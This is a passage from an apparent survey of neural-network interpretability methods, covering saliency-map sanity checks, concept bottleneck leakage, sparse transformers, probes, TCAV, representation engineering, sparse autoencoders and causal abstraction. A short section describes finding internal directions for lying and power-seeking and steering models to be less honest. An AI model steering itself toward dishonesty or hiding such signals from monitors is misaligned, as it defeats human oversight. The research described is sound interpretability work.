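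Saliency maps use the network's internals. A program calculates the gradient of the score for a label, such as "bird", with respect to every pixel, and colours the pixels with large gradients. For a model that computes *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, the gradient is the pair of weights (*w*₁, *w*₂). For a deep network, the program works backwards from the score, layer by layer. The maps are often noisy, so researchers invented variants. SmoothGrad averages the maps for several slightly altered copies of the image, and Guided Backpropagation sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network.

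### Saliency maps from randomised networks

Researchers often chose among these variants by how convincing the pictures looked. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that this was a poor guide. They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, until nothing the networks had learned was left, and drew new maps at every stage. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change as the weights are replaced.

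The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, while those from Guided Backpropagation stayed the same however many layers were random. Integrated Gradients maps still showed the outline of the bird, although their pattern of positive and negative values soon bore no relation to the original. In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels in the training data, so that a network could only memorise them. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant.

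"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines in an image without any network or training, and found them strikingly similar. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird and knows that the label is "bird" can conclude that the network has looked at the right thing.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) complicated the verdict on particular methods by finding that the outcome of the checks depends on the task. When images contained several objects but only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object, and its maps looked different for trained and random networks. But the general case against saliency maps has become stronger. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work from 2019 in which researchers manipulated the maps without changing the network's predictions, and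 a 2024 proof that no such method can meet a set of intuitive requirements across broad classes of models. Researchers have since run random-weight tests on many other kinds of explanation.

People who build understandable networks also use the weight-randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* describes an image network from 2025 that is designed to produce its own maps of the regions that matter, and those maps changed greatly when the network's weights were randomised. Passing the test shows that a map depends on the weights, which is necessary for faithfulness but does not prove it.

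### Making a network name its concepts

Rudin's rule lists suit tables with columns such as age or arrests, which images don't have. For images, she favours networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. Such a network classifies a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow by adding up how closely its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. Other researchers make the network predict concepts that people have chosen.

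In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built a model designed to be understandable that grades arthritis from knee x-rays. The first part, *g*, estimates ten things that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The second part, *f*, grades the arthritis from those ten numbers alone, so the prediction for an image *x* is *f*(*g*(*x*)). A radiologist who thinks that a "bone spur" is a flaw in the image can correct that number and see how the grade changes. She learns what the model would have predicted with the corrected number, but not what causes arthritis.

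The approach requires people to label the concepts in the training images. Developers can then train the two parts separately, or jointly by minimising the error in the final answer plus λ times the error in the concepts.

On x-rays, the jointly trained model was about as accurate as an ordinary network, with a typical error of 0.418 against 0.441 on a scale from 0 to 3. Supplying the true values of two concepts reduced the error to about 0.3. On photographs of 200 bird species, described by 112 attributes such as wing colour, the jointly trained model got 19.9% wrong and the ordinary network 17.5%. A model whose parts were trained separately got 24.0% wrong. But when Koh and colleagues put each species against a new kind of background, the ordinary network got 62.7% wrong and the jointly trained model 48.2%.

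Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested whether the numbers in a bottleneck represent the concepts they are labelled with. They gave x-ray models a bottleneck of only one concept. A model with only one fact about a knee should grade it badly. For the tenth concept, a model that received the radiologists' true value had a typical error of 0.80, but the jointly trained model had an error of only 0.44, so its one number must have carried other information about the knee.

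This is possible because the concept is a number with decimals. A model could output 0.71 for a bone spur in a mildly affected knee and 0.74 for one in a severely affected knee, and the second part could learn to tell them apart. Researchers call this leakage. When Margeloiu and colleagues trained the two parts separately, the error was 0.79, about what the concept alone would give.

They also found that saliency maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird. This evidence is weaker because, as they concede, saliency maps may not suit the purpose. The labels could also be responsible, because Koh and colleagues had given every bird of a species the same attributes. A network could therefore work out the wing pattern by recognising the species from any part of the bird.

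Measuring how accurately a model predicts its concepts does not reveal leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes comparing two simple classifiers, one that receives the predicted concepts and one that receives the true ones. Wherever the first classifier does better, the predicted concepts must contain extra information. Leakage matters most when people correct a model's concepts. According to *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), correcting a concept in a leaky model can make its answers worse, because the correction also removes the hidden information. Koh and colleagues had seen this in an x-ray model whose training gave the concepts little weight.

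Preventing leakage can make a model perform worse. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a strict bottleneck may discard information that the chosen concepts miss, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) warns that the loss of performance can be substantial. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes an alternative, a side channel that openly carries the remaining information. But if the side channel also carries information about bone spurs, that information can still affect the model's prediction after the radiologist corrects the bone spur concept.

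Even without leakage, only the model's step from the concepts to the output is understandable. The part that detects concepts such as bone spurs is an ordinary deep network, and it is as opaque as any other.

Training can also undo a meaning that designers build into a network's weights. In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) start with weights that exactly carry out a known procedure for measuring the texture of an image, then limit how far training can move them. The original interpretation is only approximately true of the trained network, and the distance the weights have moved gives some idea of how large the error is.

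### Networks with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make a whole language model understandable without choosing any concepts for it. Current language models are transformers, a type of network in which nearly all the weights are normally nonzero and one neuron can affect thousands of others. The researchers trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. With only a few connections per neuron, a model can't easily spread one concept over many places.

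"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" tested weight-sparse models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, it searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task while every other part of the model stayed frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary transformer that predicted text equally well.

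The quotation mark circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. Early in the network, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head, which copies information from earlier positions in the text, uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type. The model then outputs the matching mark. The circuit still works when everything else in the model is frozen, and the model fails when only the circuit's parts are frozen.

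Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket too few. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary transformers of similar ability. A test like this could change Alfred's mind.

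The successes are small, though. Gao and colleagues explained three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, and chose them because they looked simple. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts left out of the explanation add another 1,217. In harder tasks, concepts are still spread over several parts that also do other jobs. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models.

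A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method ever to produce a model that competes with the strongest ones. They hope to reach the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020, and to look for the same patterns in larger networks.

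They also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the bridges to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to output the other mark. This may help explain existing models, but it again raises Rudin's problem that a second model has to match the first.

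### Readable models at a larger scale

Julius Adebayo, who led the 2018 test of saliency maps, now runs Guide Labs, a company that builds language models to be readable from the start. In *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024), he argues that research on already trained models has yielded plausible explanations but no systems that people can reliably steer. The company's main evidence is a model with eight billion weights. Guide Labs reports in *Steerling-8B* (2026) that the model was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and performs "within range of" models trained on two to seven times as much data.

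*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives the design as a sum,

*h* = *k* + *u* + ε,

where *h* is the list of activations from which the model predicts text. The term *k* adds up contributions from concepts that people have labelled, and *u* adds up contributions from concepts that the model learned without labels. Guide Labs describes ε as a small correction. Users can turn a concept up or down without retraining. The company also says, in its summary of the research, that both ability and readability improved as it increased the computation for training about a thousandfold.

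If that holds up, a readable language model need not be as inefficient as weight-sparse training suggests. But Guide Labs compared Steerling-8B with models of similar size, which are far weaker than the best current systems. The design is also less transparent than a strict bottleneck, because *u* and ε can carry information that no label describes. The concepts come in at the end of the network, so they don't reveal how the earlier layers arrived at them.

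In a forum post about *Steerling-8B*, one writer objects that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look readable even if those concepts had no effect on its decisions. If turning a concept up or down changes the text as its label would lead one to expect, that is some evidence against this objection. It does not rule out leakage, where the concepts carry information beyond their labels. Correcting the concepts in Koh and colleagues' jointly trained x-ray model made its grades more accurate, but Margeloiu and colleagues found that models trained the same way encoded extra information in their concepts.

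## The view that networks contain human concepts

Koh et al. and Guide Labs trained networks to work with concepts that people had labelled. Other researchers think networks already learn such concepts in ordinary training, so the task is only to find them. They would agree with Lucie's bank that a single neuron's output may have nothing to do with her. But they would look at all 128 neurons in the layer together, because a pattern across them might represent heavy debt even if no single neuron does.

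*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this view to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton and others described how a network can spread a concept over many units. Studies from the mid-2010s found some neurons with a plain meaning, such as ones that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so listing a meaning for each neuron would describe most networks badly.

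Most researchers who hold this view treat a concept as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. The activations of a layer with two neurons are a point on a plane, and those of one of SmartCredit's layers are a point in a space with 128 dimensions. If the points for applicants with heavy debts lie further in some direction than the points for other applicants, that direction is a candidate for the concept of debt. To support the claim that it represents debt, researchers have to read the concept from the activations and also change the output predictably by changing the activations, which is much harder.

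Some researchers who hold this view work top-down, choosing a concept such as honesty and looking for the direction in the network's activations that represents it. Others work bottom-up. They split the activations into thousands of directions and then ask what each one means.

### Reading a concept with a probe

The simplest top-down tool is a probe. Researchers run a finished network on many labelled inputs, record the activations *a* of one layer each time, and fit a formula that predicts the label from them. The network itself does not change. For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes

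*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*).

Here *w* · *a* is a weighted sum of the activations, like the one a neuron computes, *b* is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is close to 1 for inputs with the property and close to 0 for inputs without it. Suppose the activations are (2, 1), the weights are (1.5, −1) and the constant is −1. Then *w* · *a* + *b* = 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the probe gives a 73% chance that the input has the property. The weights give a direction, since *p* rises as the activations move along *w*. If there are several labels, such as noun, verb and adjective, the probe has one set of weights for each and picks the label with the largest sum.

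Barez and colleagues describe a wave of studies between 2016 and 2019 that looked for information such as grammatical categories or sentence length in a layer's activations, and usually found it.

### Does BERT encode parts of speech?

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, learned by filling in missing words, and nobody taught it grammar. Yet probes on language models of that period could identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, with more than 97% accuracy. One could take this as evidence that BERT "encodes" parts of speech.

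But the probe may have learned the task on its own. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains that a probe could learn that the numbers for "walk" go with the label "verb". It would then have memorised a word list, without using anything the network had computed about the word's role in the sentence.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. They gave each distinct word a random label, so that "walk" might always be an adjective and "table" always a verb, relabelled the whole text accordingly, and trained the same kind of probe on it. No language model can have learned these labels in advance, so any success should be due to the probe. They then calculated

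selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels.

A probe that gets 97% on real labels and 95% on random ones is mostly good at memorising, so we learn more about the network from one that gets 97% and 70%. The gap between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity. On parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small multi-layer networks of similar accuracy. Hewitt and Liang also compared a layer of ELMo, another language model of the time, with a random representation. Probes labelled parts of speech about as accurately from either but were much more selective with ELMo, so accuracy alone gave little sign that ELMo's training had done anything.

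Other researchers accepted the need for a baseline but disputed this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the random task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but a control task gives it the same label every time, so the best model for the task is one that only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether random labels isolate the probe's own contribution. Its method, which prompts the language model, scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap made it the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. One possible reason for the high score on random labels is that activations encode the word's identity, which is enough to determine its label. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*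 (2020) replaces accuracy with a measure of how briefly the labels can be described given the activations, and reports that this needs none of the tuning that selectivity requires.

Better baselines still do not show that BERT uses parts of speech. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar and colleagues (2020) tested this by erasing whatever revealed a word's part of speech from BERT's activations. They then passed the altered activations to the layer that predicts words and measured how the predictions changed. If BERT relies on a property, removing it should make the predictions worse. They repeated the test for other properties and concluded that high probe accuracy does not mean the model uses the property to predict words.

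This conclusion is about probes and does not mean that BERT ignores grammar. Removing a property that a probe can read does sometimes lower performance, but researchers learn that by removing the property, not by probing for it.

The same would hold for SmartCredit. A probe on an early layer might well reveal that Lucie follows French film fans, because the network has not yet discarded that part of its input, but her score might be the same without it. Networks do not always use the information that researchers can read out of them, and when Lucie asks for reasons, she is asking which information affected her score.

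### Testing with concept activation vectors

In 2017, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues at Google tried not only to detect a concept in a network but also to measure its influence. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* describes their method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), and illustrates it by asking how much stripes matter to an image classifier that recognises zebras.

The user first collects photographs of striped things and random photographs, and runs both sets through the network. The user then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer. The concept activation vector *v* is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped side. So far this is an ordinary probe, except that the user can define the concept with as few as 30 pictures from a search engine.

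The next step measures what happens to the zebra score if the activations for a zebra photograph *x* move slightly in the direction *v*. With *h* for the part of the network that turns the layer's activations *f*(*x*) into the zebra score, the sensitivity is

*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*.

The gradient ∇*h* gives how much the score would change with each activation. If the gradient is (0.4, −0.2) and *v* is (0.6, 0.8), then *S* = 0.24 − 0.16 = 0.08, so more "stripedness" would raise the score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which *S* is positive. If *S* is positive for 80 of 100 photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8.

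Even a random set of pictures yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues retrained the vector, typically 500 times, with a different batch of random photographs each time. They kept the concept only if the scores differed reliably from 0.5. Using this test, they rejected a result in which dots seemed important for zebras.

The method found that red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras. It also linked the concept "female" to the label "apron", a connection the network was not explicitly trained to make. For a better test with a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image, and varied how often the caption was right. Removing the captions showed which networks had relied on them, and the TCAV scores closely matched these results. Fifty people who tried to judge the same thing from saliency maps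 were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A concept vector can also help explain a network's mistakes. One network that graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4 often graded mild cases as moderate. TCAV showed that, for the mild grade, the network was sensitive to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade.

TCAV comes closer than a probe to measuring whether a network uses a concept, but its gradient only describes the effect of a tiny change in the network's activations, possibly one that no real photograph would produce. The concept vector also reflects whatever its examples have in common. When Kim and colleagues trained a vector on pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes, the closest matches were pinstripes. If a user had labeled this vector "authority", the calculation would not have revealed a problem with the label.

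### Representation engineering

Language models made it possible to look for more abstract concepts. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) looked for truthfulness, probability, morality and emotion, and for processes such as lying and seeking power. They borrow a distinction from neuroscience between explaining a system by the connections between individual neurons and explaining it by activity across whole populations of neurons. They favour the second approach and compare their method to a brain scan.

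In "Representation Engineering" (2023), Zou et al. find a concept by giving the model many short texts and asking it to consider how much of the concept each one contains. To find a process such as honesty, they give the model the same material twice, once with a prompt that calls for honesty and once with one that does not. They record the activations and fit a linear model to them to get a direction called a reading vector. The method needs no labels, so it avoids annotators' biases.

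*Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) describes the whole approach as two steps, reading and control. Reading measures how far the activations for a new text lie along the vector, which gives a running score for, say, honesty. Control changes the activations. The simplest way is to add a multiple of the vector,

*a*′ = *a* + *c* · *v*,

where a positive *c* should make the model more honest and a negative *c* less. Zou and colleagues reported that increasing honesty without any labels raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test that tempts models to repeat common misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points over simply asking the questions.

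This is better evidence than a probe's accuracy, because the researchers changed the activations and the behaviour changed as they had expected. Their label for the vector is less certain. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that if the honest examples are also more formal, the same vector fits "honesty" and "formality" equally well. Researchers can only separate the two with examples that are honest but informal, or formal but dishonest. Joshi and colleagues also mention work from 2024 in which linear probes were accurate, but pushing the model along the same direction did not reliably change its behaviour.

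### The case against tracing mechanisms

Zou and colleagues presented their approach as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out a network's computation part by part. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, go further and say that researchers should assume this attempt will fail. Hendrycks also co-wrote *Representation Engineering*.

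Their main argument is that neural networks are complex systems, with huge numbers of parts and countless weak connections. Scientists rarely explain such systems from the bottom up. Meteorologists do not follow every molecule in the air, and psychologists do not add up a person's neurons. People cannot even explain all of their own decisions, such as why they chose one parking space over the next. Hendrycks and Hiscott add that nobody should expect to compress the terabytes of weights in an advanced model into a paragraph. If that were possible, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. Any summary that people can hold in mind will also leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

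Hendrycks and Hiscott support this with earlier results from the field. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months on a circuit in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and the parts they found did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. In a 2021 study of BERT, a neuron seemed to respond to one clear kind of sentence, but the pattern vanished when the researchers switched to another set of texts. Networks also keep much of their behaviour when someone deletes entire layers, which suggests to Hendrycks and Hiscott that single parts matter less than their organisation.

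The argument from size, like the complexity theorems, does not rule out short explanations of single behaviours. It would also count against representation engineering, since a single vector for honesty leaves out nearly everything, including unusual cases. Some of the failures on their list do not concern mechanisms. Saliency maps, for instance, mark parts of an input without tracing any computation. A network that still works after losing layers may have backups for them, which makes mechanisms harder to find but does not show that there are none.

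The comparison with weather is more persuasive, but it also gives a reason for caution. Temperature is a good high-level quantity because physicists know how it relates to the motion of molecules and because different thermometers agree. A direction labelled "honesty" lacks this kind of support until researchers test it.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Top-down methods find only the concepts someone thought to look for, while sparse autoencoders look for features without specifying them in advance. Sparse autoencoders are based on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks represent many more features than they have neurons by giving each feature its own direction and using only a few at a time. Directions that share neurons interfere with one another, but the interference stays small as long as most features are inactive.

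The autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. For the activations *x* of one layer, it first computes a strength for each of *m* features,

*z* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ),

where *W*ₑ is a table of weights, *b*ₑ a list of constants, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Then it tries to rebuild the activations by adding up the features' directions *d*ⱼ in those strengths:

*x̂* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ + *b*.

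Training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₘ),

averaged over many inputs. The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is a penalty for using features, and λ sets how heavy it is. The strengths are never negative, so their sum is small only if most of them are zero or close to it.

In a layer with two neurons, an autoencoder could represent the activations (3, 4) with one feature per neuron, at strengths 3 and 4, or with a single feature in the direction (0.6, 0.8), at strength 5. Both rebuild the activations perfectly, but if the penalty is λ = 0.1 times the sum of the strengths, it is 0.7 for two features and 0.5 for one. If (3, 4) and its multiples turn up often, training will favour the single diagonal feature, which inspecting individual neurons would not have suggested. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest strengths, setting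 the others to zero.

A single layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 activations per word or piece of a word, and an autoencoder for that layer may have 73,728 features. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. Early work on small models found features for DNA sequences and legal terms. Because there are too many features to describe by hand, researchers usually have a language model write the descriptions. They then score each description by how well another model, given only that description, can predict where the feature is active.

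By 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all trained sparse autoencoders on large models. In March 2025, DeepMind made the work a lower priority because the features had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests. Whether the features are real is a separate question from how useful they are in practice.

### Features from networks with random weights

If autoencoders find what a network has learned, they should find much less in a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested autoencoders much as Adebayo and colleagues had tested saliency maps. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to about 7 billion weights. They compared the trained models with copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers,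 and with the same models before training. As a control, they also fed a trained model noise in place of words, so that no word had a consistent meaning.

The researchers trained autoencoders on 100 million tokens, with 64 features for every activation in the layer and 32 features active at a time, and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion weights, described each feature and then tried to identify the passages whose marked words had activated it. Random networks scored far closer to trained networks than to the noise control. This held across the sizes the researchers tried, and they got similar results when they repeated part of the experiment with a billion tokens.

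The scores also didn't reflect other defects. On a model with a billion weights, Heap and colleagues trained a tiny autoencoder with two features per activation and four active at a time. It rebuilt the activations clearly worse, but the descriptions of its features scored about as well.

One explanation is that the words in the text may already have the sparse structure that autoencoders look for. Suppose the input to a layer is *x* = *Dz*, where *z* is a list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and *D* holds the features' directions. Multiplying by a random table of weights *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*. The directions change but the same few features are active, so a random network can pass this structure along without having learned anything.

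Other researchers replied in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, whose title refers to a study that questioned brain scanning by scanning a dead fish. One pointed out that the sample features from the random networks each responded to a single word, such as "small" or "tasks". Such features are easy to describe and predict, so they score highly. Another quoted a 2023 Anthropic test on a one-layer model with random weights. Anthropic's researchers found many features for single words but could not make sense of the rest, which fired on seemingly arbitrary sets of contexts.

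Evidence from Heap and colleagues supports this reply. They measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different words. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In random networks it stayed low. Only trained models had features that responded to many different words and still matched their descriptions. Heap and colleagues say their result shows that a high average score is not evidence that autoencoders have found what trained models learn, but does not show that autoencoders miss it.

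Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomised the autoencoder in three ways. One version fixed the features' directions at random values, another let training move each direction only slightly from its random start, and a third fixed the weights that decide when a feature is active. These versions did about as well as fully trained autoencoders on the usual tests, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for picking out known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to the model's output. This suggests that the tests don't measure what an autoencoder has learned. The last result is the most worrying for the concept view, because changing the output as predicted was supposed to be the stricter test.

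Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features to test whether autoencoders could recover them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common, yet accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth design recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, the fourth design recovered 99.9%, while one of the others recovered only 3 of the 3,200. An autoencoder can therefore find the true features under the right conditions, but reconstructing the activations well does not show that it has found them.

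More selective tests may help, such as checking whether a feature reappears when training is repeated. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, changing only the random starting point. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though some appeared in nearly every run and others in almost none. Deleting stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively.

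A feature that recurs across training runs is unlikely to be an accident of one run. It might still reflect the text more than the model, so researchers also need to compare the model with one that has random weights. Features that appear in only some runs may arise because different runs divide the same region of the activations in different ways, which is one instance of the wider problem of rival explanations.

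### Do the claims match the evidence?

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of how often researchers on networks' internals use language stronger than their methods support. They sorted evidence with the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, which ranks association lowest, then intervention, then counterfactuals. If a model refuses some requests, a probe that predicts refusal from the activations provides an association. Replacing the activations and seeing the refusal rate change is an intervention. The top rung is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened in one particular case, such as what change would have made the model refuse a request that it answered.

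The sample was 50 papers from 2021 to 2026, chosen to cover the main methods rather than at random, and it yielded 186 claims. Each claim got two scores from 1 to 3, one for the rung its method reaches and one for the rung its wording implies. Probing scores 1, and deleting or replacing activations scores 2. "Correlates with" scores 1, "causally affects" scores 2, and "encodes", "represents" and "the circuit" score 3. The gap is the wording score minus the method score, or zero if that is negative. A paper that uses a probe to claim that BERT encodes parts of speech would have a gap of 2.

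Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, extracted and coded the claims under human supervision. The team checked 43 of them against the original papers, and 84% needed no correction. Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 53.5% had a gap, which was one rung for 41.1% and two rungs for 12.4%. Gaps were about as common in abstracts (53.3%) as in the rest of the papers (52.9%), so lack of space does not explain them. Papers on circuits had the highest average rate of gaps, 64%, and applied papers had the lowest, 35%.

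The exact figure is uncertain. When seven language models coded the same claims again, their agreement was 0.66 for methods and 0.56 for wording, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The team had set a threshold of 0.6 in advance. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% to 66% across the models, and Claude Opus 4.5 itself found only 42% when it worked from a single fixed prompt. All seven models may also share habits from similar training data. If phrases like "the circuit" only name what researchers found, the original figure falls to 47%.

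Joshi and colleagues warn against treating the gaps as proof that the findings are wrong. Some papers with strong language had been replicated several times. The team also ignored hedges such as "may encode" in its coding, because it wanted to know what a hurried reader might take away.

The scheme is least reliable in how it classifies the word "encodes". The coding rules put it on the top rung, but the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer other researchers lists "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. A probe is therefore enough to show that BERT encodes parts of speech under the checklist, but not under the coding rules, where the claim is about what BERT does with them and a probe cannot establish that, however accurate it is.

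## The view that a network implements an algorithm

Many researchers who study the internals of networks think that questions about a network's procedure, such as what BERT does with parts of speech, have right answers. On their view, training leaves a network carrying out particular steps, just as a cash register adds in either decimal or binary, and a higher-level explanation is correct if it describes those steps. Learning that SmartCredit's activations contain information about Lucie's debts would not satisfy them, because they would also want to know whether the network first weighs her debts against her income and then combines the result with her late payments, or reaches 550 some other way.

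This realism about algorithms is a stronger claim than the claim that networks contain concepts, since two networks could contain the same concepts and combine them differently. It is also easier to test, because anyone who says that a network takes certain steps has to predict what would happen if one of those steps had produced a different result.

### Mechanisms

Biologists explain a heartbeat by describing the parts of the heart, what those parts do (contract, open, close) and the order in which they do it. Philosophers of science call this arrangement a mechanism. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, proposes to explain neural networks the same way. The parts would be neurons, circuits or patterns of activation, the activities would be operations such as adding up inputs and cutting off negative values, and the organisation would be the way one part's output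 feeds into the next.

To find a mechanism, scientists break a behaviour down into simpler tasks and the system into parts, and match the tasks to the parts. Philosophers call this decomposition and localisation. Sometimes scientists also rebuild the mechanism as a working model, which is a harder test because a model built from an incomplete explanation won't work. Rabiza's example is a 2021 study at OpenAI of a circuit that detects curves in an image classifier called InceptionV1. The researchers set out to state what the circuit does as an algorithm that people could read, and to build that algorithm into a new network from scratch.

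Localisation, or matching tasks to parts, commits an investigator to realism, because it means claiming that something in the system really does perform each task. Rabiza grants that practical interests decide how far down an explanation goes. A cardiologist, for example, can usually stop well above the molecules, but whether a valve opens doesn't depend on her interests.

A system can have a mechanism that researchers fail to find. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which Jonas and Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor. Although they could observe every part of the chip, and engineers had designed it in modules, the methods failed to recover its meaningful high-level properties. Methods for studying neural networks could fail in the same way, and some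 researchers have tried to state exactly when a system carries out a proposed procedure.

### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) treats both the network and the proposed algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. The network's variables are its activations, and the algorithm's variables are a few quantities that a person can follow.

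An alignment connects the two. It gives each variable of the simple model its own group of activations, and a function that translates the values of those activations into a value of the variable. It can also leave activations out. The simple model *H* is a causal abstraction of the network *L* if every intervention *i* that the alignment covers satisfies

τ(*L* after *i*) = *H* after ω(*i*).

Here ω translates the intervention on the network into an intervention on the simple model, and τ translates the network's resulting state into a state of the simple model. One can change the network, run it and translate the result with τ, or translate the change with ω and run the simple model. If the two results ever differ, the simple model is not an abstraction of the network under that alignment.

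*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the test with a network that adds three digits, *a*, *b* and *c*. A person might add the first two and then the third, so one hypothesis is that the network computes *S* = *a* + *b* and then *S* + *c*, and that some group of activations, *L*₁, carries *S*.

We can test the hypothesis with an interchange intervention. On the base input (1, 2, 3), the simple model computes *S* = 3 and outputs 6. On the source input (4, 5, 6), it computes *S* = 9 and outputs 15. If we put the source's *S* into the base run, the simple model outputs 9 + 3 = 12. To do the same to the network, we run it on (4, 5, 6) and record the activations at *L*₁, then run it on (1, 2, 3) and overwrite *L*₁ with the recorded values. If the hypothesis is right, the network will output 12, although neither input adds up to 12. An output of 6 would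 mean that *L*₁ made no difference, and 15 would suggest that *L*₁ carries the whole total.

A single success proves little, because the answer would also be 12 if the network added *b* + *c* first and *L*₁ carried that sum, giving 1 + (5 + 6). The source input (4, 5, 9) distinguishes the two hypotheses. *S* is still 9, so the first hypothesis still predicts 12, but the second predicts 1 + 14 = 15. To establish the first hypothesis, the researchers would have to show that its prediction holds for every pair of inputs, of which there are a million when each number is a digit from 0 to 9. They would also have to find the activations that carry *c* and test those.

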